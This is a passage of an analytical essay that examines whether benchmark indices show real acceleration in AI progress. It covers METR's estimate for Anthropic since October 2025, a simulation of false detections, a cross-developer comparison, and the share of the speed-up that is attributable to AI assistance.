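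The 80% horizon is a better test because METR has more tasks of that length. Naam's reading of about four hours is 1.8 doublings above Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, whereas Todd's estimate implies 2.4. The index may therefore have exaggerated the jump by about a third. Measurement error could also explain the difference, and METR had tested an early version of the model.

### The test on simulated data

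Random error can also create a false acceleration or hide a real one. To measure how often this happens, Ho and colleagues simulated a history of AI models whose true abilities they knew. In a typical setup, about 600 models and 30 benchmarks appeared over ten years. Abilities rose steadily until the start of 2027 and faster after that, while benchmark difficulty rose steadily throughout. Each model had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks.

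Their program estimated the models' abilities from the scores, then fitted a line with one bend to the abilities of the best models. The program also chose the date of the bend. It counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was steeper by more than a set factor. With moderate noise and all models accelerating, it detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. Increasing the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only some did. The share of models that accelerated in the second case is 25% in the paper's main text but 10% in an appendix.

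When the simulated data contained no acceleration, the program reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose speed doubles in 20 of 100 cases and the program detects all 20. It will also raise about 30 false alarms among the other 80, so only 40% of its alarms will be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further. They also note that the 1.95-fold acceleration of April 2024 falls just short of their threshold for a doubling.

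The simulation was easier than the real problem at the ends of the scale. It kept only scores within set limits, such as 5% and 95%, which removed the results nearest the floor and ceiling. It also seems to have generated the scores with the same logistic curve that the program later fitted, so the units were correct from the start. The 38% therefore measures how often noise can look like an acceleration, but not how often a stretched scale can. Researchers could test the effect of a stretched scale by simulating steady progress with kinked curves like the one in the example, then fitting ordinary logistic curves to the scores.

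Measuring an acceleration is also harder in METR's study than in the simulation, because one company's releases provide far less information about a trend than sixty simulated models a year. METR's confidence interval accounts for some of the resulting uncertainty, but if it treats October 2025 as a known date for the break, it omits the uncertainty from choosing that date.

### Comparing developers on the same part of the scale

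Comparing developers is another way to detect a stretched scale. If part of the scale gives too many points for a given gain in ability, every developer should appear to speed up while crossing it, whereas a real acceleration at one developer need not appear at the others. The comparison has to use the same part of the scale rather than the same calendar period, because a developer that is ahead may have crossed the stretched part earlier.

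Ho and colleagues' estimates are enough for a small version of this check on the 2024 acceleration. The table converts them to points on the published index and uses the models' release dates.

| Developer | Progress up to about 130 | Points per year | Progress from about 130 to 141 | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o, 14 months | 3.5 | GPT-4o to o1, 7 months | 20 |
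| Anthropic | Claude 2.0 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 11 months | 10 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, 11 months | 12 |

OpenAI's pace of improvement increased almost sixfold at a score of about 130, while Anthropic's rose by only about a tenth. A stretched scale should have made both appear to speed up, so the difference suggests that the 2024 acceleration was mostly real progress at OpenAI. This fits Epoch AI's observation that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic also introduced it while crossing this range and sped up much less.

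Six scores are limited evidence, but moderate errors in them would not remove the contrast between the two companies. If the scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were each off by 2.4 points in the least favourable direction, OpenAI's pace would still have tripled, while Anthropic's would have risen 1.8-fold. This check can't show that OpenAI's progress was equally fast outside the benchmarks. Reasoning may have helped most with the mathematics and science questions that many benchmarks contain, so the index could have risen faster than general ability.

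The data permit only a rougher comparison for Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. If a stretched scale fully explained the acceleration, and the other leading developers had crossed the same range in the same period, the estimate should have stayed near 1.9. Even if the entire 1.4 were due to the scale, a further factor of about 1.36 would be specific to Anthropic.

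That calculation is only suggestive. The other developers may have really sped up, so 1.4 doesn't measure the stretch. They may also have entered the stretched range before October 2025, which would have raised their earlier pace and hidden the effect. Anthropic's 1.9 includes unreleased models, which other companies don't usually make available to outside researchers. Its earlier figure of 1.7, from before METR added the newest ones, is closer to 1.4.

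METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. When Mythos appeared, Todd similarly noted that Anthropic had been lagging. Scores that are too low just before the break are especially misleading because they make earlier progress look slower and later progress look faster.

Suppose Anthropic's best score rose by 19 points in the 19 months before October 2025 and by 23 points in the following year. The pace would have increased 1.9-fold, from 12 points a year to 23. If the October 2025 score was three points too low, the company gained 22 points before the break and 20 after it, and the pace increased only 1.4-fold. METR's estimate uses many models, so an error in one model's score would matter less, but an error shared by the models around the break could have a similar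 effect.

Dates can cause a similar problem, because a model may finish training months before its release. If an analyst dates older models by their release and unreleased ones by the end of training, the newest scores shift earlier relative to the older ones, and progress looks faster than it was. A convincing comparison would use the same kind of date for every model and include several developers' models on the same benchmarks, with scores well away from 0% and 100%.

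### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. This estimate needs separate evidence, because the index would show the same bend whether the cause was AI assistance, a new training method or better-organised research.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration of late 2025, and it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part. Anthropic's staff reported large benefits from AI, and in informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

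Several of METR's reasons for doubt concern the acceleration itself, so they also bear on how much progress AI can have added. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces METR's list in German. The study may overstate the acceleration because AECI focuses on tasks whose results are easy to check, or Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It may understate the acceleration because some growth rates have recently increased further, or the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects outside the tests.

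The 80% also applies only to the extra speed, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the old pace is 1 and the current pace is 1.9, the extra speed is 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72, or 38% of current progress. If the current pace is really 1.3, AI's contribution is only 0.24. Mismeasuring 1.3 as 1.9 would therefore triple AI's apparent contribution, even if the 80% were exactly right.
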